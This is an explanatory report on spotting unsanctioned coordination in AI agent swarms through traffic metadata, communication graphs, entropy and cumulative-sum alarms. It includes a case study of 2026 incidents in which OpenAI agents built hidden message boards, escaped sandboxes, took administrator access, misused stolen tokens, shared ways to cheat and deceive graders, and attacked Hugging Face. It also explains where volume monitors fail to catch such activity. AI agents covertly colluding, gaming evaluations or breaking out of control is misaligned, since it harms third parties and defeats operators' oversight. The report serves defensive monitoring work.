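# Detecting emergent group behaviour in AI agent swarms from traffic and population statistics

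## What can be seen of a swarm without reading its messages

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans a step, carries it out with software tools, looks at the result and plans the next step. An agent swarm is many such agents that run at the same time and can affect or contact one another, whether or not anyone intended them to. Agents can affect one another without holding a conversation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, count as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that one of them writes.

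Emergent group behaviour is a pattern of joint activity that no operator assigned and that nobody could see in any one agent's record. Swarms have begun to show it over unsanctioned channels, which agents improvise from services meant for something else. Operators cannot read everything the agents write. It is not yet clear how much an observer can learn from the number and timing of messages, who contacts whom, and statistics over the whole population.

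### Joint activity with and without an assignment

Most large swarms do what their operators set them to do. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, which makes a code editor, organised hundreds of agents into planners, workers and judges for a single software project. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents working on the equations of fluid flow. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such role-based interaction from open-ended settings, in which agents have no assigned roles and researchers watch what develops.

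A swarm working on an assigned task can look much like a conspiracy in traffic logs. Both can show dense contact between agents, a few very busy coordinators, and hundreds of agents turning to one target. The difference lies in the operator's instructions, so anyone who monitors the traffic also needs a record of them.

A swarm's behaviour can be partly assigned and partly emergent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company gave 45 agents a shared forum and an identical prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although Anthropic had not assigned any division of labour. That specialisation is emergent group behaviour, and there was nothing wrong with it, so anyone who detects such a pattern still has to work out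 whether it matters.

Under the other part of the definition, no single record reveals the pattern, so monitoring agents one at a time is inadequate. Stanley, in *Operation-Level Security for the Swarm Era*, describes an attacker who sends many requests to a company's support desk, each from an apparently different customer with a locked account or a login fault. Each ticket looks ordinary, but together they form a systematic search for the weakest step in the account-recovery process. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, makes the more general point that a group may have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. According to *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), when agents share posts on people's behalf, the dynamics of the population determine whether a post spreads, rather than any single agent's choice.

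### Why reading fails, and three levels of access

The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in July 2026 held about 63,000 short messages. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 525 hours to read them, or thirteen weeks of full-time work. Thirty seconds is an optimistic estimate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes messages that were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. METR's investigators gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, which used roughly $400,000 in computing credits and made mistakes that people did not catch for some time.

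Adding reviewers is of limited help. Reid and colleagues describe how, when agents produce more than people can check, reviewers come to trust the automated output, tire of repeated approval requests, and begin to review by reflex. This can go on for a long time before a failure slips through.

How much an observer can find out depends on what the observer may look at. Three levels of access cover the cases.

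An observer with **metadata only** can see a message's sender, recipient, time, size and type of request, but not its content. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, writes the visible part of a message m as obs(m) = (src, dst, t, ℓ, d), for source, destination, time, length and direction. Encrypting the content hides none of these. On a collection of real traffic between agents, Dangol's classifier identified the type of task from metadata at six times the chance rate, but it lost this ability on workflows whose shape was absent from its training data. Unplanned coordination is likely to have an unfamiliar shape, so metadata should be better for detecting that something has changed than for identifying what it is.

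Metadata can also reveal a message's purpose or even its text. If a request is addressed to an agent labelled "contract-review", the address shows what the request is for. On the July board, the agents wrote messages as directory names, so a list of directories contained the text of the messages.

In **aggregate content classification**, software sorts every message into categories and people see only the totals. An operator might learn that messages about tampering with a test rose from 5 to 300 in an hour without reading any of them. This scales well and protects privacy, but someone has to choose the categories, and the totals include the classifier's mistakes. METR's classifier was so unreliable at separating attempts to trick a scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs that the investigators merged the two categories.

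The third level is **a person reading messages**, usually a small selection, which an AI system may have picked out. Reading is the most direct way to learn what agents say they are trying to do. However, *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) points out that agents with a secret convention can coordinate through messages that look innocent. It proposes a test that rewords a message while keeping its meaning, then compares how the intended partner and an uninvolved agent react. If the rewording changes the partner's reaction but not the outsider's, the partner is probably reading a code.

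### The signals in a swarm of ten

Suppose a company runs ten coding agents, A to J. Agents A to E repair a billing program and F to J repair a website, and each has its own file to fix. In a normal hour they send about 40 messages in total, and each agent exchanges messages with two teammates. At 14:00 one day, F writes to all nine others. Within minutes, seven of the ten agents have opened the script that grades their repairs, although nobody asked them to.

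Traffic rises slightly, from 40 messages an hour to about 48. Volume is the easiest signal to collect, but it is also one of the easiest to misread, because a new batch of agents or a harder task raises it too. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a system with limited bandwidth sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. These agents had no other means to coordinate.

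Timing reveals more than hourly totals. F sends its nine messages within a minute and the seven agents open the script within the next five, but the total for the hour barely changes. An observer can also measure how quickly replies follow messages, or whether agents change their activity at the same time. Stanley considers synchronised change the strongest sign of central direction, because a wave of activity that stops or reroutes as soon as it meets resistance is difficult to fake perfectly.

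To show the pattern of contacts, the observer draws a communication graph, a network whose points are agents and whose links are messages between them. An agent's degree is the number of other agents it is linked to. In the normal hour every agent has degree 2. After F's messages, F has degree 9 and no other agent has more than 3, which makes F a hub, an agent with far more links than most. Density is the share of possible links that exist. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, of which 10 were in contact before F's messages and 17 afterwards, so density rises from 22% to 38%. A community is a set of agents with more links among themselves than to the rest. The two repair teams were communities with no link between them, and F's messages have now linked them.

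Someone who had never read the messages could still see the hub and the bridge between the teams. The hub and bridge would look the same if the company had just made F a team leader.

Population-level metrics leave individual agents aside and describe all of them with one number. The simplest is a share: the fraction of agents working on the same file has gone from 10% to 70%. Entropy measures how evenly the agents are spread over all the files:

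H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents on file i, log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, and Σ is the sum over every file in use. Ten agents on ten files give H = 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten agents. With seven on the grading script and three still on their own files, H falls to 1.36 bits. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally popular files that would produce the same entropy, which here falls from ten to about 2.6. If all ten agents opened the script, entropy would be zero. Entropy is useful when the observer doesn't know in advance which target the agents will converge on.

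Agents can also converge without exchanging messages. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game and removed every direct channel between them, but they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Their communication graph would have been empty. An observer can instead build a coordination network, which links agents that behave alike, as researchers do with social media accounts.

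AI agents behave alike even without contact. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a game, 18 of them gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Reid and colleagues list "correlated decision-making at scale" as a risk in its own right, in which independent agents act on common signals and reach the same decision with no explicit coordination. This can do real damage, but it also makes similarity among copies of one model much weaker evidence of contact than similarity among people would be.

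### Baselines and the detection of change

A density of 38% might be routine in one swarm and alarming in another, so detectors compare each measurement with a baseline, a record of normal activity. AWS's guidance for cloud customers, *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies*, recommends recording message rates, response delays, errors for each pair of agents and changes in the shape of the graph during normal operation before turning on anomaly detection. Operators who skip this step get either many false alarms or missed detections.

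A baseline can also be wrong in less obvious ways. If agents were already using an unsanctioned channel during the recording, the baseline includes that traffic as normal. If the operator keeps updating the baseline, a slow enough change becomes part of it and goes undetected. If the number of agents varies from day to day, the total number of messages mostly reflects the launch schedule, so messages per agent are a safer measure.

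The obvious way to use a baseline is to raise an alarm whenever a value is far above average. That works for sudden jumps and misses small changes that last. The cumulative-sum rule, which statisticians developed for quality control and usually shorten to CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Each period t is one hour here, and x_t is the value in that hour, such as the number of messages. The baseline average is μ. S_t is the running sum after hour t, S_(t−1) is the sum one hour earlier, and S_0 = 0. The allowance k is the amount of excess that the rule ignores, so that ordinary fluctuation doesn't accumulate. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a quiet night from offsetting a busy morning. The threshold h is the accumulated excess needed to raise an alarm.

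The version in *XCHART Statement*, a manual for the statistics package SAS, measures everything in standard errors, the typical random variation in each sample. On this kind of scale, the statistics program SigmaXL gives 0.5 as the usual value of k and 4 or 5 for h. If μ = 40 and the standard deviation is 6 messages for the ten agents, then k = 0.5 × 6 = 3 and h = 4 × 6 = 24.

| Hour | Messages (x_t) | x_t − μ − k | S_t |
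|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00–14:00 | 38 | −5 | 0 |
| 14:00–15:00 | 46 | 3 | 3 |
| 15:00–16:00 | 44 | 1 | 4 |
| 16:00–17:00 | 49 | 6 | 10 |
| 17:00–18:00 | 47 | 4 | 14 |
| 18:00–19:00 | 52 | 9 | 23 |
| 19:00–20:00 | 50 | 7 | 30 (alarm) |

An alarm set to trigger when a single hour is three standard deviations above average would require 58 messages in that hour, and no hour reached that threshold. The cumulative sum triggers an alarm at 20:00. It can also be applied to density, to the share of agents at one target, or to entropy with the sign reversed.

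Engineers choose k and h by looking at the average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. According to SAS, it should be long while nothing has changed and short after a shift. If hourly counts vary independently around a stable average, the settings above give a false alarm about once every 340 hours (two weeks), which is tolerable for one swarm of ten agents.

### Rare events among ten thousand agents

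False alarms are much less tolerable when every agent has its own detector. Checking 10,000 agents once an hour takes 240,000 checks a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that detectors flag one in every 1,000 harmless cases, this would produce about 240 false alarms a day. If one real event occurred that day and a detector caught it, it would be one alarm among 241, or about 0.4%. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need about 40 hours to review a day's alarms.

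This is the base-rate problem, in which even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms because real events are rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is therefore the limiting factor for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. In the example, that rate would have to fall to about one in 240,000 for half the alarms to be real. The problem remains even when events are more common. In a scenario from a UT Austin lecture, 1% of traffic consists of attacks and the detector is right 90% of the time, but about 92% of its alarms are false.

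Pooling the checks over groups reduces the number of false alarms. With the 10,000 agents divided into 100 groups of 100, testing each group's total once an hour takes 2,400 checks a day. At the same 0.1% rate, these checks produce an average of 2.4 false alarms a day. One real event that day would make up about 29% of the alarms, and a person could investigate all of them in a morning.

Pooling can also make a shared change easier to see. Suppose each agent sends an average of 4 messages an hour, with a standard deviation of 2, and coordination adds one message an hour to each. For a single agent, this increase is half a standard deviation, and a threshold set for 0.1% false alarms would detect it in about one hour out of 200. For a group of 100, the increase is 100 messages an hour, but the standard deviation is only 20 because random variation grows with the square root of the group's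 size. The increase is therefore five standard deviations, and a threshold with the same false-alarm rate would detect it in about 97% of hours.

That calculation assumes that the agents vary independently, but agents built on one model often don't. If the hourly counts of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the group's total rises from 20 to 66. An increase of 100 messages is then only one and a half standard deviations, and the detector catches it in about 6% of hours. I expect this to be a serious obstacle in practice, given how uniform Anthropic's agents were.

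Pooling can also hide a small coordinating group. If only five agents in the group of 100 are coordinating, their five extra messages are hard to detect in the total, so a detector works best when its groups match the ones that are really forming. Natural candidates are communities in the communication graph and sets of agents that have turned to the same target. Testing every possible group would produce too many false alarms again, because even ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) first sets a limit on false positives, then calibrates a combination of behavioural and timing tests to fit it. With that limit in place, the detector provably does no better than chance below a certain rate of covert signalling.

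An operator can also pool alarms over time, for example by acting only when the same agent triggers alarms in two consecutive hours. If false alarms are independent, 240 a day would produce about one such pair every four days. They often won't be independent, because an agent with an unusual but innocent job will trigger the detector hour after hour. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is expensive, or ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

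### Lead time

Waiting reduces the time left to intervene. Lead time is the interval between when a signal could first be seen and the harm that followed. Usually the harm follows an escalation, the step from unsanctioned contact to harmful joint action. Suppose that at 23:00 the ten agents replace the grading script with one that passes everything. F became a hub at 14:00, so the graph gave a lead time of nine hours. The cumulative sum of message counts triggered an alarm at 20:00, leaving three hours. On the July board, the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began a little over two days after the first message.

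Lead times reconstructed after an incident tend to overstate how useful the signal was, because the investigator already knows which agent and which file to look at. At 14:00 nobody knew that F mattered, and a detector sensitive enough to flag F would also have flagged every new team leader in the company. A lead time should therefore be reported with a false-alarm rate, since reducing false alarms also delays detection. With h at 30 instead of 24, the company would have had fewer false alarms but would still have been waiting for an alarm at 20:00.

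## OpenAI's first message board, May to early July 2026: warnings that did not stop the runs

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training and testing new models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent can reach. Many sandboxes had no internet access, so OpenAI let the agents in them install software from Artifactory, a package repository made by the company JFrog and hosted on OpenAI's own servers. Agents in separate runs used the same repository, often with the same login. METR noted that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see which packages others were fetching even before any of them tried to communicate.

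Almost all public information about the first message board comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators worked mostly on the July attack. The earlier training incidents were outside their remit, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. The main account is a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found this report notably less technical than Hugging Face's. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled a chronology from a talk that OpenAI gave earlier in August at the Black Hat security conference.

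### From a missing file to administrator access

The earliest trace is a file that an agent wrote to Artifactory on 20 April. OpenAI lists it in a table of events as the first known case of its kind, but starts its narrative on 8 May, with an agent whose spreadsheet task depended on Google Drive links. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. After a long search for a workaround, the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the outside material. The attempt failed but left a file behind.

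The first message followed on 12 May, at 17:06 UTC. An agent in another training run lacked a protein database file, reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It did not expect much to come of this. In its written reasoning, quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent considered leaving such a note and added "but likely no."

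By the next day other agents had found notes like this one and begun to add their own. The shared login allowed them to write files as well as read them, so they didn't have to break into anything. Also on 13 May, an agent that did have internet access looked for the same missing file on Hugging Face, using a login token that its owner had left exposed online.

The activity then escalated over six weeks. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. That day, agents in a run that OpenAI considers unrelated used other people's exposed tokens to write files to Hugging Face. On 17 June agents exchanged messages on a second copy of the repository. The first evidence of agents explaining a break-in technique to one another on the board dates from early on 26 June. Less than 14 hours later, agents had administrator access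 to Artifactory.

Those agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software through a known weakness. Until 4 July they used their new access to create accounts, install add-ons that ran commands on the server, and share the results on the board.

An observer who saw only metadata might have noticed the board very early. OpenAI meant its agents to download packages, so an upload was an unusual type of request. The file of 20 April is the earliest confirmed write to that copy of Artifactory in 2026. A rule that flagged agents' uploads might therefore have raised almost no false alarms. This is uncertain because OpenAI has not said how many harmless uploads agents made in those weeks.

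A communication graph would have been harder to draw. The note of 12 May named no recipient, so it would have linked two agents only once another agent opened the file. Many agents also shared one login, so a log sorted by account would have shown them as a single very busy user, and an observer would have needed another way to identify each sandbox. The finished graph would have been easy to interpret. OpenAI intended agents to be isolated from one another in most of its training and testing, so the normal number of links between separate runs was zero.

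### What staff saw and what they decided

Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said which team this was, how it noticed or what it decided, but the runs continued. Connection logs can reveal forbidden internet access, but someone probably had to read the file or the agent's reasoning to recognise that the file was a note to other agents. The team's observation was the most informative warning of the period because it identified the behaviour itself only two weeks after the first post.

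The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep inside its research environment. In a port sweep, a program tries the same ports, which are numbered entry points for connections, on many machines to see which respond. The tool could detect the sweep from the pattern of connections, without reading any messages. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

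OpenAI has not given the responders' reasons. One plausible explanation is that the scanning looked like part of the test, since ExploitGym agents are told to attack software and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. But each agent was assigned a particular target program, and OpenAI's research network was not one of the targets. The detector had worked and the responders had found the right cause, so the failure on 27 June was one of judgement. The investigation was also incomplete, because agents had taken administrator access the evening before and responders found evidence of this only on 5 July.

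Late on 4 July Artifactory stopped working under the load of the agents' activity. An outage is a volume signal that can be noticed without reading any messages and with hardly any monitoring, since it affects everyone who needs a package. It is also very crude, because the alarm threshold was the server's capacity rather than a departure from normal behaviour. Eight days of administrator-level intrusion had stayed below that threshold. The cause could not be identified from the load alone, because package downloads, commands, relayed web requests and messages all add to it. OpenAI's report gives no message counts for May and June, so outsiders cannot check whether a cumulative-sum rule would have triggered an alarm sooner.

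On 5 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and staff who were restoring the server opened a security incident. They found an administrator-level account and repositories that nobody had authorised, along with the command-running add-ons and altered settings. They could see all of this in the server's configuration without reading the board. The responders took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

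That was a thorough response to a compromised server, but OpenAI states that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time." Staff had already seen the board at least twice. The people deciding what to do about Artifactory evidently lacked that information, or had it in a form that did not show why it mattered.

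### How much time the warnings gave

Agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Lead times in the table are in calendar days before that date.

| Date | Signal | Did seeing it require message content? | Decision | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Use of the board and forbidden internet access | Probably, to recognise the board | Runs continued | 46 days |
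| 27 June | Port sweep | No | Evaluation continued | 14 days |
| 4 July | Outage caused by volume | No | Staff worked to restore the server | 7 days |
| 5 July | Monitoring alert and signs of administrator-level compromise | No | Staff rebuilt the server; evaluations resumed on 7 July | 6 days |

These figures measure lead time from when staff saw a signal. Measured from when a signal first existed, which was the post of 12 May, the lead time is 60 days. Staff opened the security incident only five days and nine hours before the compromise, so the final margin, counted in hours, was smaller than the table suggests.

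Whether a warning counts as early also depends on which harm it is measured against. Agents had misused other people's Hugging Face tokens by 26 May. The port-sweep alert came 14 days before the Hugging Face compromise, but a day after agents took over Artifactory on 26 June.

A long lead time helps only if staff can use it to change what happens. The July attack came from evaluations that started on 7 July or later. Stopping the run of 27 June would not have prevented those evaluations unless OpenAI had also asked why agents in separate sandboxes were communicating.

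Acting on the late-May observation could have achieved more. According to Willison, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, with access to Artifactory and to notes left by earlier models. METR also describes the internal model in the July evaluations as "highly persistent", so this was probably the model behind most of the attack. If OpenAI had closed the channel when the team made its observation, about 16 days before that training began, the model could not have learned from this board that contacting other agents is useful.

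OpenAI has not published how often port sweeps or odd file writes in its research environment turned out to be harmless. In a programme that tests hacking ability, that false-alarm rate could be high, which is some excuse for not treating the sweep alone as an emergency. The excuse became weaker once responders traced the sweep to a message board that should not have existed.

### Why wiping the repository did not end the behaviour

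OpenAI had a rebuilt Artifactory running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Staff removed the shared login from new research runs, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. The rebuild also cleared the message board. Fortune (2026) reported in its coverage of the Black Hat talk that OpenAI had tried to curtail the agents' messaging, but OpenAI later called the clearing a "side effect" of the repair. OpenAI's account fits better with its leaders not knowing what the board was, and it implies that the July response was not intended to stop the communication.

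The responders had found a flaw, blocked it and reported it to JFrog, so the incident looked closed when treated as a software break-in. OpenAI also records three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server, all of which failed. The failures showed that the new restrictions had some effect, but if agents had made the attempts, they were still looking for a way out. With the repairs in place, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July to continue measuring what the models could do.

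The rebuild left the causes in place. Agents still shared a repository that did not isolate them, and some still had tasks they could not solve. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. More importantly, the model had now learned a tendency to seek out other agents, which wiping a server does not undo. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

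OpenAI thinks the tendency began with legitimate training. It teaches its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes they generalised this to runs in which the tool was switched off. Usually an agent would leave a note for itself in a shared system. Another agent would find the note, infer that other agents were present and realise that it could use the same system to collaborate with them. Training then reinforced the behaviour. Agents with this training could start again even when no notes survived, and on 8 July they found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt Artifactory.

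A parallel case on a public website supports this explanation. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant programming wiki, to exchange tips on cheating in their tests. Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective attributed more than 15,000 edits to the agents. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had shut the agents down. If they are right, ending the activity required stopping the agents rather than just deleting their messages.

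How much a count stands out depends on the normal traffic around it. Fifteen thousand edits in two months, or about 250 a day, is conspicuous on a dormant wiki. The same number of small files could easily go unnoticed on a package server used by thousands of agents.

### A steady count with worsening content

After the attack, OpenAI re-examined one of the training runs that had contributed to the model mainly responsible. It used automated monitors to search the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat over the run, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

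Agents also probed out of bounds more and more over part of a contributing run. OpenAI mentions that they searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected network settings and tested what the available tools would allow. Some of this probing earned rewards. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the website had no function for setting one. The agent explored its environment, gained full control of its machine and changed the time that way.

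A flat total with rising severity is close to the worst case for a monitor that only counts messages. Suppose agents send 400 unauthorised messages a day, 4 of which pass on data. Over the next three days, the data-sharing messages rise to 6, 8 and 10 a day, while trivial notes fall by the same amount. The total remains 400, so its cumulative sum stays at zero. For the data-sharing messages alone, the standard deviation is about 2 if they arrive at random, so the settings from the ten-agent example become k = 1 and h = 8. Their cumulative sum rises to 1, then 4, then 9, which triggers an alarm on the third day.

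The result barely changes if the new messages are added to the old ones. The total then reaches 406 on the third day, with a standard deviation of about 20, so the rule does not count any excess below 10.

A real traffic counter would do worse than this because it would not have a separate count of unauthorised messages. OpenAI produced its flat line by classifying message content. From outside, a note in Artifactory looked like any ordinary file request.

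Counting is still useful where the correct number is zero, as it was for contact between isolated runs, because a count above zero can reveal that a channel exists. To tell whether the channel is becoming dangerous, an operator needs either aggregate content classification or metadata about consequences, such as new administrator accounts, connections to outside addresses and port sweeps. The alert of 27 June and the findings of 5 July were of this kind, and both led responders to real intrusions without anyone having to follow the conversation first.

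OpenAI's measurement covers training runs for only one model, and the company used hindsight to tune its monitors to the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. A monitor built in May could not have been tuned this way, and its categories might have missed the behaviour that turned out to matter.

### OpenAI's admission and outside criticism

OpenAI's two accounts, both published on 26 August, differ in how much blame the company accepts. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary it wrote that they "should have". It also conceded in the summary that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. OpenAI is now developing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between runs.

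Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* said more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), made the most specific criticism. He argued that OpenAI's security team clearly knew agents were exploiting Artifactory and still did not add the monitoring needed to catch the next attempt, which he called "nothing short of negligence." His objection holds even if the leaders of the July response knew nothing about the board, because the administrator-level compromise they did know about was reason enough to watch the rebuilt server closely.

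IANS recommends that companies decide in advance when unexpected agent behaviour counts as an incident, with thresholds for scanning, credential use and attempts to bypass controls. It also advises them to isolate the agent and investigate before restoring its access. With such a rule, the decision of 27 June would not have been left to whoever was on call. IANS also recommends comparing logs across agent runs.

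Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports on a later lawsuit in which a public-interest nonprofit claims OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before an "entirely foreseeable" attack. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

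OpenAI's chronology supports part of this. By 27 June, staff had seen the message board, the forbidden internet access and the use of Artifactory to move through the network. The chronology contains no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew of a plan to attack Hugging Face before 7 July, and the board agents used to coordinate that attack did not yet exist.

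## OpenAI's second message board, 8 to 13 July 2026: what the traffic showed hour by hour

When OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had allowances large enough to run for days. About 1,200 agents found one another on a new message board in the rebuilt package server. By the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

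These counts come from an outside investigation by two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI gave them free use of its models but did not pay them, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They worked from a copy of the board's entries in the server's cache, the store of files and directories where agents left their messages. They also used about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

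Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved. Within hours they worked out a way to calculate the correct answer to any task, but they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI ran no such check. Most of the board's activity over the next two days was aimed at deceiving this imagined grader, and the attack on Hugging Face began mainly as a search for information about it.

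### Two times for the first post

OpenAI and METR differ by seven hours on when the board began. OpenAI's table of events puts the first confirmed write at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while METR puts the first message at about 23:00. According to METR, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 discovered that it could create directories in the cache and made several as tests. Seven hours later, it used a directory name to ask other agents for help. That gap roughly matches the difference between the two start times, so OpenAI seems to have dated the first directory and METR the first message to other agents.

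By about 17:00, other agents had started a separate board on the same server by requesting web pages with made-up names. The board never became popular, and it cannot explain OpenAI's earlier time, because OpenAI's entry records the creation of a directory.

A monitor that has only metadata cannot distinguish a test directory from a message, so 16:01, when the first directory appeared, is more useful for it than the time of the first message. Agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, almost 61 hours after the first directory appeared and almost 54 hours after the first message.

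### A volume alarm in the board's first hours

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. These METR figures exclude files, which agents began to share only on the morning of 9 July.

Applying the cumulative-sum rule to these counts requires a normal level, which OpenAI has not published. This example assumes that agents normally created 25 directories an hour in this part of the cache, or 75 in three hours. That is probably too high, because an agent that only installs packages has little reason to create directories itself. If the requests arrive independently, the standard deviation of the three-hour count is the square root of 75, or about 8.7. As in the ten-agent example, the allowance k is half a standard deviation (4.3) and the threshold h is four standard deviations (35). Each message adds one directory to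 the normal traffic.

The monitor's settings depend heavily on what it counts. From the rebuild on 6 July to 19 July, the cache also collected about 18.8 million entries that were not messages, an average of roughly 168,000 every three hours. If the monitor had counted every new entry, its three-hour counts would have had a standard deviation of at least 410, and that minimum gives k = 205 and h = 1,640.

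| Period | New messages | Running sum, counting directories agents create (alarm at 35) | Running sum, counting all cache entries (alarm at 1,640) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:00–02:00 | 1,188 | 1,184 (alarm) | 983 |
| 02:00–05:00 | 765 | 1,944 | 1,543 |

The directory count triggers an alarm by 02:00 on 9 July, more than 50 hours before the first data disclosure. A monitor that updated its sum continuously would have needed only about 40 messages above the normal level, so its alarm would probably have come soon after 23:00, giving close to the full 54 hours of warning. The count of all entries triggers no alarm in the first six hours. Real traffic also comes in bursts, which would raise the standard deviation and further delay an alarm based on that count.

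False alarms need not have been a serious problem for the directory count. The sum at 02:00 is 34 times the threshold, so an operator could have set the threshold 30 times higher and still had the alarm at the same time. That margin depends on the assumed rate of 25 directories an hour, and it would shrink or disappear if a legitimate tool created thousands of directories whenever a batch of agents started.

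The alarm would have shown only that many sandboxes had suddenly begun to create directories. But the directory names were the messages, so anyone who responded by listing the directory would have seen agents asking one another for help.

### Why the volume alarm could not mark the attack

Once crossed, the threshold stays exceeded while the board is busy. To detect a later escalation, the operator has to restart the rule with the board's own traffic as the new baseline.

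Suppose the operator restarted the rule at 05:00 on 9 July, using the 765 messages of the previous three hours as the baseline. The standard deviation is then about 28, with k = 14 and h = 111, and a lasting rise of just 10% would trigger the new alarm within six hours. The board grew much more than that, averaging about 1,600 messages every three hours from then until the end of 13 July. The alarm would almost certainly have sounded again well before the attack because more agents were finding the board. It would have kept sounding if the operator kept restarting the rule.

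Traffic peaked on 11 July, the day the attack spread. But OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them joined the board, which would have raised the total even if no agent had changed its behaviour. Counting messages per agent would correct for this, but it would not show that hundreds of agents dropped other projects to attack Hugging Face, which was the more important change. An agent that switches from sending three messages an hour about the grader to sending three an hour about Hugging Face leaves the count unchanged.

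Traffic fell at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR does not know why they stopped, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. The remaining agents kept extracting data until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, so the fall could also have misled someone watching only the volume of traffic into thinking the problem was over.

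File sharing distorts the volume further. Agents split each file into pieces small enough to fit in directory names, on average about 180 pieces per file. These pieces made up 87% of the board's 1.2 million entries. After the morning of 9 July, a count of new directories therefore measured mostly how many files agents were sharing and how large they were. An observer could probably separate pieces from messages by their length, since each piece filled its name with encoded data, but would have to know that agents were sharing files this way.

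### A baseline made mostly of cheating

The assumed rate of 25 directories an hour describes what agents should have been doing. Many detectors instead take their baseline from recorded traffic, an approach that would have failed badly on this server.

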